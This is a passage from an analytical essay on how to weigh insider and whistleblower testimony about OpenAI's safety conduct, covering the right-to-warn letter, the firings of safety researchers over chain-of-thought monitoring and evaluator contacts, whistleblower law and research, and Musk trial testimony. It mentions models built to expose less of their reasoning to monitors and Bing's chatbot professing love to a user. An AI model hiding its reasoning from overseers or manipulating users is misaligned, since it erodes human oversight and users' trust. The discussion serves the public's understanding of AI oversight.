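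| Google DeepMind, former staff | 1 | 0 |

The five former OpenAI employees who signed by name were Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signatory still working at one of the companies. Readers have only the organisers' word that the four anonymous current employees worked at OpenAI.

The signatories argued that AI companies know much more than anyone else about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. The companies have only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society, and they have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments can supervise the companies, the signatories said, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking to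 anyone except the company. They added that whistleblower law does not fill the gap, because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them did not involve any.

They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. No agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and no retaliation through an employee's vested equity.
2. A process, verifiably anonymous, for raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
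3. A culture of open criticism in which staff may raise risks publicly, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Where an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first.

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is good evidence about secrecy, because leaked documents had just confirmed that OpenAI tied equity to silence. It contains no date, model or test result, so it cannot support a claim that OpenAI skipped a safety check. Warren and Trahan nevertheless wrote to Altman that its signatories had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". Those words do not appear in it. They closely match Kokotajlo's explanation of his own resignation, so the two lawmakers seem to have attributed one man's judgement to the group.

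In reply, OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its existing channels, an anonymous "integrity hotline" and the new Safety and Security Committee, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to ‘human extinction’*. Both were internal, and Altman sat on the committee at the time. The signatories had asked for a route to regulators and independent experts, so the reply addressed only part of their request. OpenAI's spokesperson also argued that big companies would not subscribe to its products if they were unsafe. Customers can judge whether ChatGPT is reliable at work, but they can't see OpenAI's access controls or unreleased models.

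Some staff still at OpenAI objected on other grounds. Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher there, argued on X that the letter would in effect let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they judged it right, and that product teams would then stop including them in sensitive discussions. This is a serious objection to the last principle, because an adequate process is hard to define and the employee would be the first to decide whether one existed. Safety staff excluded from those discussions would also know less and be less able to prevent harm. The objection is much weaker against the other three principles, which would not let anyone publish confidential information. Achiam spoke freely under his own name while he worked at OpenAI, but he was defending his employer.

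### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024 a group of OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets. They relied on its Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. As Warren and Trahan quote the complaint, its authors alleged "systemic violations" and made four objections:

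- The non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even though the terms broke the law.
- Staff had to waive the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

These objections concern the wording of contracts, so the SEC could have judged them without deciding whether OpenAI was safe. No public order or settlement appears to have followed, but this is weak evidence either way because the SEC investigates in private and may close a case without announcing it. The complaint is best cited as an allegation about documents, some of which the press had already published.

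Members of Congress responded with questions for OpenAI. In an August 2024 letter, summarised by Longterm Wiki, a senator asked for records of changes to the company's agreements, employees' requests to make disclosures, and any SEC investigation. Warren and Trahan asked how many reports had come through the hotline that OpenAI said it had introduced in March 2024, how many had reached the board, and whether anyone had suffered for using it. Outsiders would learn far more about how free employees were to speak from the answers than from the existence of a hotline.

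### The firings of October 2026

The exit agreements restrained people who were leaving, while the dispute over Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang is about what current staff may say and to whom.

All three worked on safety and alignment. Current AI models write out their intermediate reasoning in a "chain of thought", which staff can read to catch misbehaviour. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper, co-written with Wang, that urged companies to preserve it. In the summer of 2026 Balesni campaigned inside OpenAI for an agreement between companies not to build models that reveal less of their reasoning. Korbak was METR's main technical contact when OpenAI let it investigate the Hugging Face attack.

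On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but exposed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal story, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker, and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of those chats used disappearing messages. A week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies that he leaked anything to The Information.

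The three cases differ, and OpenAI's general statements do not separate them.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's comment on the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He contacted a third party through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | It had not approved Signal, but Signal was not the only reason |
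| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets first | The same |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not the problem |

OpenAI first said the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). On 9 October it added that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns. It declined to discuss individual cases (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It told NPR that the three had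 broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. In a letter to its oversight bodies, they also denied acting "outside the mandates of our jobs", as quoted in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by advocates for AI whistleblowers. Korbak wrote in a post, reported in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), that he believes the real reason for his firing was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

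Much of what OpenAI and the researchers say is less contradictory than it sounds, because OpenAI's public complaint is largely about procedure and the researchers' denial is about content. Someone can break a rule about which app to use without sending an outsider anything secret. Korbak could also be right about OpenAI's motive even if he broke a rule, because a company can enforce a neglected rule against the people it finds inconvenient.

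Several facts favour OpenAI's account. The investigation began with a leak, which gave the company a reason, unrelated to staff opinions, to examine staff contacts. Nobody disputes that some of the three used Signal, or that Wang had opened an email meant for someone else. Other facts favour the researchers. All three say that OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled, and the company has published no details. People within the company had also disagreed about how much METR should see, and Korbak favoured more access. News reports add little evidence for either side, since most repeat the same posts on X and the same company statement.

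OpenAI holds most of the evidence that would decide the dispute. The written policy on outside contacts, with its date, would show whether a rule against Signal existed when the three used it. A record of Balesni's authorisation would show its limits. The most informative evidence would be a comparison with the others whom security staff questioned. If some of them had also used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain the difference. Some of the chats may be gone, which would hurt everyone, including the researchers if the messages were innocent. A lawsuit could force the company to produce documents. A former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued over a similar claim, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

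Whatever the cause, the dismissals may have made other staff more cautious. Korbak told the Journal that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or to raise safety concerns. His account is secondhand and he had a grievance, but such fear is plausible after three colleagues were dismissed without a public explanation. Robinson still published his reasons for resigning in the same week.

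Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to explain what the three fired researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). They set a deadline of 13 November, but as members of the minority party they could not compel an answer, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one. The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, about poor monitoring of new models in testing. OpenAI had left those warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter from Casar. If the report is right, staff had raised concerns inside the company that outsiders did not hear about at the time.

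The fired researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR. Instead, on 16 November, it signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, according to the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The terms are narrower than the employee-level access that Altman had promised in September, and the three fired researchers regard them as a retreat. Apollo Research, one of the assessors, may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI has refused to attest. Employees can therefore speak to an assessor with real access to OpenAI, but Apollo cannot publish their accounts on their word alone.

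### What the law now protects

California has gone furthest with SB 53, its frontier AI law, which passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The law makes developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, duties that Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) describes. It also bars developers from punishing employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report, on reasonable grounds, that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep the person who used it informed.

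This meets one of the main complaints in the right-to-warn letter, because employees can now safely report a danger even if it isn't illegal. But the threshold is high. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. A complaint that a launch left too little time for testing might not reach it. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with power to act, but not to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. Korbak's internal warnings might qualify, but his messages to Greenblatt probably would not.

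The European Union's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in late 2025. The EU's general whistleblower rules were due to cover breaches of its AI Act from August 2026. Those rules help most when the person reporting works in Europe, but nearly all the testimony about OpenAI came from staff in San Francisco.

There is less protection at the federal level. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations of federal law, and would prevent employers from making them sign those rights away. It does not appear to have become law, and in October 2026 House members were still asking Altman for a promise. State protection may not last. A leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had circulated would override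 much of California's law, according to Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, although his account does not mention the whistleblower provisions.

Because of these changes, how much a reader can infer from silence depends on the date. Before 23 May 2024, silence from a former OpenAI employee meant almost nothing. Since then it has meant a little more for people whom the company released, though they still cannot safely publish details. California's law has also made silence from current safety staff harder to interpret, because it protects reports to the attorney general that the public does not see. People also find it easier to speak as part of a large group. In July 2026 over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, whereas two years earlier no current OpenAI employee had signed *A Right to Warn* by name. But the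 2026 signatories were criticising the pace of an industry, which is much safer than accusing one's own employer of a particular failure.

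## Whether a grievance or a rival interest discredits a witness

Insiders who do speak face another objection: that they are bitter, or work for a competitor. OpenAI's side used a version of it against Musk at the trial of his lawsuit in spring 2026. Altman put Musk's attacks down to "jealousy", Newsday (2026) reported, and said that Musk had tried to beat OpenAI down while starting a rival. Applied to the former employees and directors, the argument has three steps:

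1. The critics left OpenAI in conflict with it.
2. People in conflict with a former employer exaggerate.
3. Their claims therefore deserve little weight.

There is some truth in each step, though less than the argument needs.

### Which came first, the quarrel or the complaint

Several of the eight main witnesses left in conflict. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats after failing to remove Altman, OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, and Leike resigned after a long disagreement with management. Saunders is a less clear case, since he left quietly and criticised the company only months later. Campbell left because OpenAI was dissolving her team. The company let her look for another job there, but she found none where she could continue the same work.

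For most of the others, the conflict was about the practice they later criticised. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats because they had already accused Altman of not being candid, so losing the seats cannot be why they made the accusation. It may affect how they tell the story now, since they have a controversial vote to justify.

A reader can often check whether a witness complained before the quarrel with the company began. If so, the quarrel does not explain the complaint, and the early version is the better one to quote. Sutskever wrote his memo about Altman's honesty in 2023, when he was still OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. Aschenbrenner has said that the company warned him over a security memo he sent to directors, well before it fired him. OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his dismissal.

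If readers discounted everyone with a grievance, a company could discredit any internal critic by firing them, and the companies that treated internal critics worst would face the fewest witnesses considered credible.

### A motive to speak and a motive to lie

A grievance can make a person more willing to talk without making them less truthful. Suppose, for illustration, that a contented former employee has a 10% chance of speaking publicly about a real security flaw they know of, and a 1% chance of alleging one if there is none. An allegation from that person is then ten times as likely if the flaw exists as if it doesn't.

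If a grievance makes the person five times as likely to speak, whether the allegation is true or false, the chances become 50% and 5%. The ratio is still ten, so the evidence is as strong as before. But if resentment also makes the person careless, so that the chance of a false allegation rises to 25%, the ratio falls to two and the evidence is much weaker. A grievance therefore weakens the testimony only if it raises the chance of a false allegation by a larger factor than the chance of a true one.

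Resentment is a good reason to discount a critic's judgements but a weaker reason to discount his observations, because an invented observation is easier to expose than an unfair judgement. A witness can also judge unfairly in good faith. He might call a launch "rushed" because he is applying a harsher standard than he would have applied when he was happier.

### What researchers found in other industries

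In the best-known study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each to find out who first exposed it. In 152 cases it was someone other than the company's management or board. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group, while the SEC exposed 7%.

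Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties because of the disclosure. The percentages suggest that there were only 17 named employees, so this is about 14 people. A reader who ignored witnesses with a grievance would have ignored most of these employees, even though their allegations had passed the researchers' screening for frivolous cases.

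In some cases the grievance may have come first. In 29% of cases the named employee had sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the company had fired these people for raising the problem internally or they had exposed it in revenge for being fired. But any revenge cases had passed the same screening as the rest.

The study began with scandals that had already surfaced, so it leaves out false accusations that never became scandals. It can show that aggrieved employees are sometimes right, but not how often. All the cases ended without a court verdict on the fraud itself, which is why the study calls them "alleged".

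The researchers also tested how money affects disclosure. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered, and this reward is much easier to earn in health care than in most industries. Employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds in the sample, compared with 14% elsewhere. The share of frivolous suits was lower in health care, so a selfish motive seems to have produced more disclosures without more bad cases. This evidence is indirect because the study counted frivolous suits by shareholders, not false accusations by employees.

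Other evidence on rewards is less favorable. Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found that only 30% of whistleblower lawsuits under the same law ended in a settlement, and that in only half had the whistleblower first reported the problem inside the company. They wrote that this raised the concern of "many meritless allegations". The other 70% were not necessarily false, because a suit can fail when the evidence is weak. Whistleblowers were less likely to report internally at firms with weak governance, and those firms were less likely to investigate, so going straight to an outsider may reflect a sensible view of the company.

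*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) is the study closest to the question of aggrieved witnesses. It used 934 allegations of financial misconduct made between 2002 and 2010, all from complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which handles whistleblowers' claims of retaliation, so every whistleblower in the data had a grievance. When one of them was involved in an enforcement case, the company and its employees paid higher penalties, guilty executives received longer prison sentences, and regulators began proceedings sooner. According to Compliance Week, a 2014 draft of the study put the increase in penalties at 30% and reported that prison sentences nearly doubled.

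Regulators and prosecutors evidently found these people useful. But Call and colleagues studied only cases in which the government took action, so their comparison leaves out allegations it dismissed. Employees may also be more likely to report the worst frauds, in which case the heavy penalties would reflect the severity of the fraud rather than the employees' help.

Internal complaints are far more common and mostly less dramatic. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports made through the hotlines of more than 1,000 listed American companies. About 55% concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and 0.7% concerned accounting. Firms with more reports went on to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. That would be hard to explain if most reports were frivolous complaints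 from underperforming employees who expected to lose their jobs, a worry Stubben and Welch mention.

Welch reported in Security Magazine that managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate second-hand reports than first-hand ones. One possible reason is that people who report first-hand often complain about their own treatment, which is hard to prove and gives them a personal stake. If so, second-hand testimony from a colleague with nothing to gain may be more reliable than hearsay usually is. However, some of the managers who made these decisions may have had reasons to reject a complaint.

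The best evidence on the character of people who report wrongdoing is a survey of 7,663 officials in 118 agencies, presented in *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (Brown 2008). Officials who had reported wrongdoing outside their normal duties had much the same attitudes to their jobs and managers as those who had not, and the researchers found "little evidence" that they were disgruntled or embittered. They concluded that almost any employee might speak up or stay silent, depending on the circumstances.

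German employers reported something similar. Only 4% of the 700 companies surveyed by the accounting firm KPMG had received deliberately false or vengeful reports, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Major Study Busts the Myth of the ‘Vengeful Whistleblower’* (2021). The headline overstates the finding, because the 4% is a share of companies, not of reports, and nearly a quarter of German companies had no whistleblower system, which would keep the number of reports they received low. The outlet also campaigns for whistleblowers.

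### How much of this applies to OpenAI

Most of this research is about fraud, where the law defines the offence and a regulator's action or a settlement gives researchers a rough test of whether the accuser was right. Very little of what insiders have alleged about OpenAI was illegal. No statute sets how many days a company must spend testing a model, and no court will rule that the Superalignment team received too little computing power. Brown's survey is closer to the OpenAI case because it covered immoral and illegitimate conduct as well as illegal acts.

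Even so, the study is a poor match for the testimony about OpenAI, nearly all of which comes from people who had left and were speaking in public. It sampled officials still in their jobs, and fewer than 1% of the whistleblowers among them had ever gone to the media. Those who took their complaint outside their agency trusted management less than those who kept it inside, though this may have been because management had let them down.

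None of these researchers measured how often aggrieved former employees are right about conduct that is legal but possibly unsafe. Their results do undermine the idea that a grievance suggests an accusation is false, especially for plain claims of fact, such as who could copy a model. The results are little help in judging whether a critic is right about how much safety work is enough. OpenAI's critics also could not hope for a government reward, though a book, a speaking career or standing among people who worry about AI can also be a reward.

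### Musk's witnesses under cross-examination

At the trial, lawyers had both the motive and the opportunity to expose biased witnesses. Besides the witnesses' own interests, the case involved those of a competitor. Musk had founded xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI the following year. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the restructuring and make OpenAI pay its nonprofit more than $130 billion, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

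On the same day, Musk's lawyers called Campbell and played McCauley's video deposition (sworn questioning recorded before the trial) to show that OpenAI had drifted from its mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk had no reason to call contented former employees, so his choice of witnesses likely left them out. That choice is much weaker evidence about whether Campbell's answers were true, because she gave them herself.

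Campbell had worked on the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. She testified that OpenAI became less focused on research and more on products while she was there, and that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. These are judgements, but her statement that about half of her team left the company instead of moving to other jobs in it can be checked. The Mendocino Voice also reports that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband the Superalignment team. OpenAI had dissolved it that May, so either she or the reporter confused two events.

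Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that commercial products need huge amounts of computing power, but she would not agree that the mission necessarily did. She also said that xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, according to a trial report on the website SarkariForms. That answer hurt the side that had called her. A witness who only wanted to help Musk or punish OpenAI would have avoided the question, so her concession is a good reason to believe the rest of her testimony.

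Four other insiders testified about whether Altman was honest with the people around him:

- **Murati** said in recorded testimony that he told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", and that he was at times deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).
- **Toner** said that no single event had led to his dismissal. The board had seen a "pattern of behavior" in his honesty and his resistance to oversight.
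- **Sutskever** confirmed that he had written the 2023 memo, which accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other.
- **McCauley** said that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

Some of these witnesses also gave answers that helped Altman. Murati has her own AI company and would gain from OpenAI's troubles, yet she testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the board for a fuller explanation. Sutskever had come to regret his part in the dismissal. He also testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake in OpenAI had felt aggressive. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026), witnesses criticised both Musk's and Altman's leadership.

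Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, had the clearest conflict of interest. She works for Neuralink, another of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children. She said that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication to it. Her word alone deserves little weight, but Toner, who has no such tie to Musk, had already said in 2024 that the board learned of the release from Twitter. Testimony from a witness with a conflict of interest can still be accurate, and it can be checked against the accounts of others who were there.

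The four did not reach their views separately. Toner said the board's move against Altman started when Sutskever confided in her, so their two accounts are not fully independent evidence. Murati, however, was describing her own dealings with Altman.

Altman's answers gave little detail. Asked if he was honest, he said, "I believe so", and changed it to "yes" when Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, challenged the wording, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. When Molo asked about what Murati and others had said, Altman repeatedly replied that he had not seen their testimony. He disputed the general picture of him as dishonest, but press reports of the trial mention no point-by-point reply. He had a larger personal interest than any other insider because his job was at risk. Molo also questioned him about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he has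 a financial stake, including the chip start-up Cerebras and the fusion company Helion, Axios reported.

Musk did no better as a witness on safety. When OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked what he knew about the company's safety protocols, he replied that it could not be safe because it sought a profit. By that reasoning, his own company, xAI, would be unsafe too. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he did not recognise the term "safety card", an informal name for the safety report published with a model. His lawyers had tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial (Ars Technica, *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*, 2026).

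Musk's lawyers paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofit governance, or at least $300,000 by his own estimate. At trial he gave opinions on events that the lawyers asked him to assume had happened, including the release of a model without a safety review. He did not know whether any of them had happened, so his opinions are not evidence that they did, regardless of his pay.

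The trial ended on 18 May, when a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding. California allows three years for a claim about a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury therefore never considered whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit's mission or whether Murati or Campbell had told the truth.

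Both sides claimed more than the jury had decided. Savitt told reporters that the verdict confirmed "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jury found only that Musk had sued too late, which an honest plaintiff can also do. It did not rule on his motives. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported Musk's statement that he would appeal and that the court had decided only "a calendar technicality". He was right that the decision was about timing, but he also said that nobody who had followed the case could doubt his accusations.

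The trial produced strong evidence about Altman's candour, which is a fairly narrow part of the safety question. Several senior insiders with different interests testified that he was not reliably candid with his colleagues or his board, and his lawyers do not appear to have caught any of them in a falsehood. His candour bears on safety because, as McCauley pointed out, a nonprofit board can control a company only if its managers keep it informed. But a chief executive can mislead his directors while his engineers test models properly, and the jury heard little about the tests.

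### Former employees who sided with a competitor or joined one

In April 2025, a year before the trial, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, Saunders and Campbell, filed an amicus brief (a submission by people who are not parties to a case) supporting Musk's position. They argued that the nonprofit's control over the company was essential to its mission and that OpenAI should not give it up.

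The twelve former employees who filed a brief supporting Musk were helping a competitor, but that doesn't mean they shared his interests. A ruling for Musk would have damaged the value of any OpenAI equity they still held, and none of the money he demanded was to go to them. Their brief was about who should control OpenAI and contained little on how the company tested or protected its models, so it should not count as testimony from twelve more witnesses to poor safety practice.

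Some witnesses have a direct interest in a rival. Leike joined Anthropic, which former OpenAI leaders had founded, less than two weeks after publishing his reasons for resigning. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Murati co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. At least one signatory of the amicus brief, Todor Markov, was working at Anthropic when he signed it.

A safety researcher who decides that OpenAI is careless will naturally look for a job at a company that seems more careful, so the opinion may have led to the job. But the new job also gives the researcher equity in a competitor and colleagues who share his opinion, so the date of his statements matters. Leike posted about computing power before he announced his move to Anthropic, although outsiders do not know whether he had already agreed to it. Anything he says about OpenAI now calls for more caution, because he is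 a senior employee of a company competing for the same customers. So does Murati's testimony, which she gave after starting her company. Sutskever's memo calls for less, because he wrote it before starting his.

### The company's defenders

OpenAI's supporters point most often to the staff letter that demanded Altman's return in November 2023. The signatories had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale could not have gone ahead if the company had collapsed. By the time of the trial, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. Anyone still holding its equity has a far larger interest in protecting its reputation than any critic has in harming it.

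That doesn't prove the signatories were insincere. A better reason for caution is what some of them have said since. Campbell told the jury that she signed because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Sutskever signed days after voting to dismiss Altman, and Murati signed too. All three later gave evidence that damaged Altman or the company. People signed for various reasons, so the letter is good evidence that they wanted OpenAI to survive, but poor evidence that they trusted Altman or approved of how the company handled safety.

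John Schulman's statement is much stronger evidence. When Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, announced in August 2024 that he was moving to Anthropic, he wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. His new employer benefits if people think OpenAI neglects safety, so he had a reason to say the opposite. He also knew the subject first-hand, having taken over responsibility for alignment work after Leike left.

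People leaving a job are often polite, and Schulman may have wanted to stay on good terms with a company he had helped found and in which he presumably held equity. Like Leike, he gave only a general judgement, with no figures for staff or computing power. The two men may both be right, since Leike was describing the months before May 2024, and Schulman ran the work in the months after the public row over Leike's departure, when OpenAI had good reason to be generous. Anyone who cites Leike on this subject should cite Schulman too.

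OpenAI's other main piece of evidence is the investigation of Altman's dismissal that an outside law firm, WilmerHale, carried out for the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances.

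WilmerHale had far better access than any journalist, and a law firm risks its reputation if it misdescribes what it found. But OpenAI was paying it, the directors who received its findings had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, and the company chose what to publish in the summary. Outsiders have never seen the evidence or the full findings. OpenAI's critics must give details before anyone relies on them, and by the same standard the summary should get about as much weight as an unsupported statement from a well-placed witness.

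Its wording is also narrower than people often assume. A board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that does not require dismissal, so the firm's conclusion that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" leaves open whether he had misled the directors. The finding about safety addresses the board's reasons, not the company's practice. Toner gave the jury almost the same reasons, honesty and resistance to oversight, but one of the examples of dishonesty she gave in 2024 was inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. The lawyers could classify that as a matter of "trust" and Toner as a matter of "safety" without disagreeing about what happened.

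### Interests to check on both sides

| Interest | Among the critics | Among the defenders | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for a competitor | Leike, Murati, Sutskever | Schulman, whose new job gave him a reason to criticise | Did the claim come before the job? |
| OpenAI equity | Former staff who kept their shares, and lose if the company suffers | Nearly all serving staff | Does the statement raise or lower the value of what the person owns? |
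| A lost or threatened job | Aschenbrenner, Toner, McCauley, the three researchers fired in October 2026 | Altman and Brockman, whom Musk asked the court to remove | Is there an older version of the claim? |
| A past decision to justify | Toner and McCauley, for dismissing Altman | The directors who kept him | Do they concede anything to the other side? |
| Someone else's choice of witness | Campbell, called by Musk's lawyers | WilmerHale, hired by OpenAI's board | Who was left out, and who decided what to publish? |
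| Personal ties | Zilis, to Musk | Co-founders and friends of Altman | Does anyone without the tie say the same? |

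## Checking a claim about launch approval: GPT-4 in India

A reader can use a witness's interests to decide which statements to check, but not to decide whether they are true. One claim that can be checked against later statements is that in 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, its joint review body with OpenAI. An insider made the claim, one of the companies denied it and then withdrew the denial, and two former OpenAI directors later added details.

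### An accusation and a flat denial

Kokotajlo made the claim in the New York Times article that accompanied the right-to-warn letter in June 2024. According to Roose (2024), he said that Microsoft had begun quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo said he "was told" that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. He added that the board found out through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

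Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and had no part in running Bing, so most of this was hearsay, and he presented it that way. Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, replied that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board reviewed and approved it. A careful reader that day would probably have sided with Microsoft, because the company could check what it had run.

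Some public evidence existed long before Kokotajlo spoke. In February 2023 Bing's new chatbot became notorious for telling Roose that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have used the chatbot months earlier. Futurism's *Beta Busted* reported that by late November 2022 some testers had described similar problems on Microsoft's own question-and-answer forum. These complaints did not depend on anyone at OpenAI, and they are good evidence that Microsoft was testing an erratic chatbot in India, but users could not tell which model was behind it.

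Microsoft told Semafor at the time that it had begun testing the chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That may be how the feature started, but the statement does not show whether Microsoft later added a newer model.

### The reversal came in 2024, not 2026

After the Times published its article, Microsoft reversed its denial. In a second statement, Shaw said that "after more research" the company had found a "small flight" (a trial of a feature on a limited group of users) in which Bing had "mixed in" results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He added that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, but that they received approval later.

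Microsoft had confirmed the test by June 2024, when a blog reposted a copy of the Times article that includes the confirmation. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* wrongly says that Microsoft confirmed it only after The New Yorker published Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation of Altman in April 2026. Madhyamam may have confused the publication dates of the two articles. The NZ Herald's copy of the Times article has only Microsoft's denial, so anyone who found that version would think that the company still disputed the claim.

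Roose wrote that Microsoft had confirmed Kokotajlo's allegations, but its statement does not cover all of them.

| Part of the claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Microsoft tested a new Bing on users in India in 2022 | Users' complaints from that November; Microsoft's second statement |
| The test used GPT-4 before its release | Microsoft's second statement, which refers to an early version and a small trial |
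| The safety board had not approved the test beforehand | Microsoft's second statement |
| The safety board learned of the test and did nothing to stop a wider release | Kokotajlo's word; the release did go ahead, with approval, according to Shaw |

The unconfirmed part matters most for judging OpenAI, because it is the only one that accuses a body on which OpenAI was represented.

### Microsoft's earlier statement that the board had reviewed GPT-4

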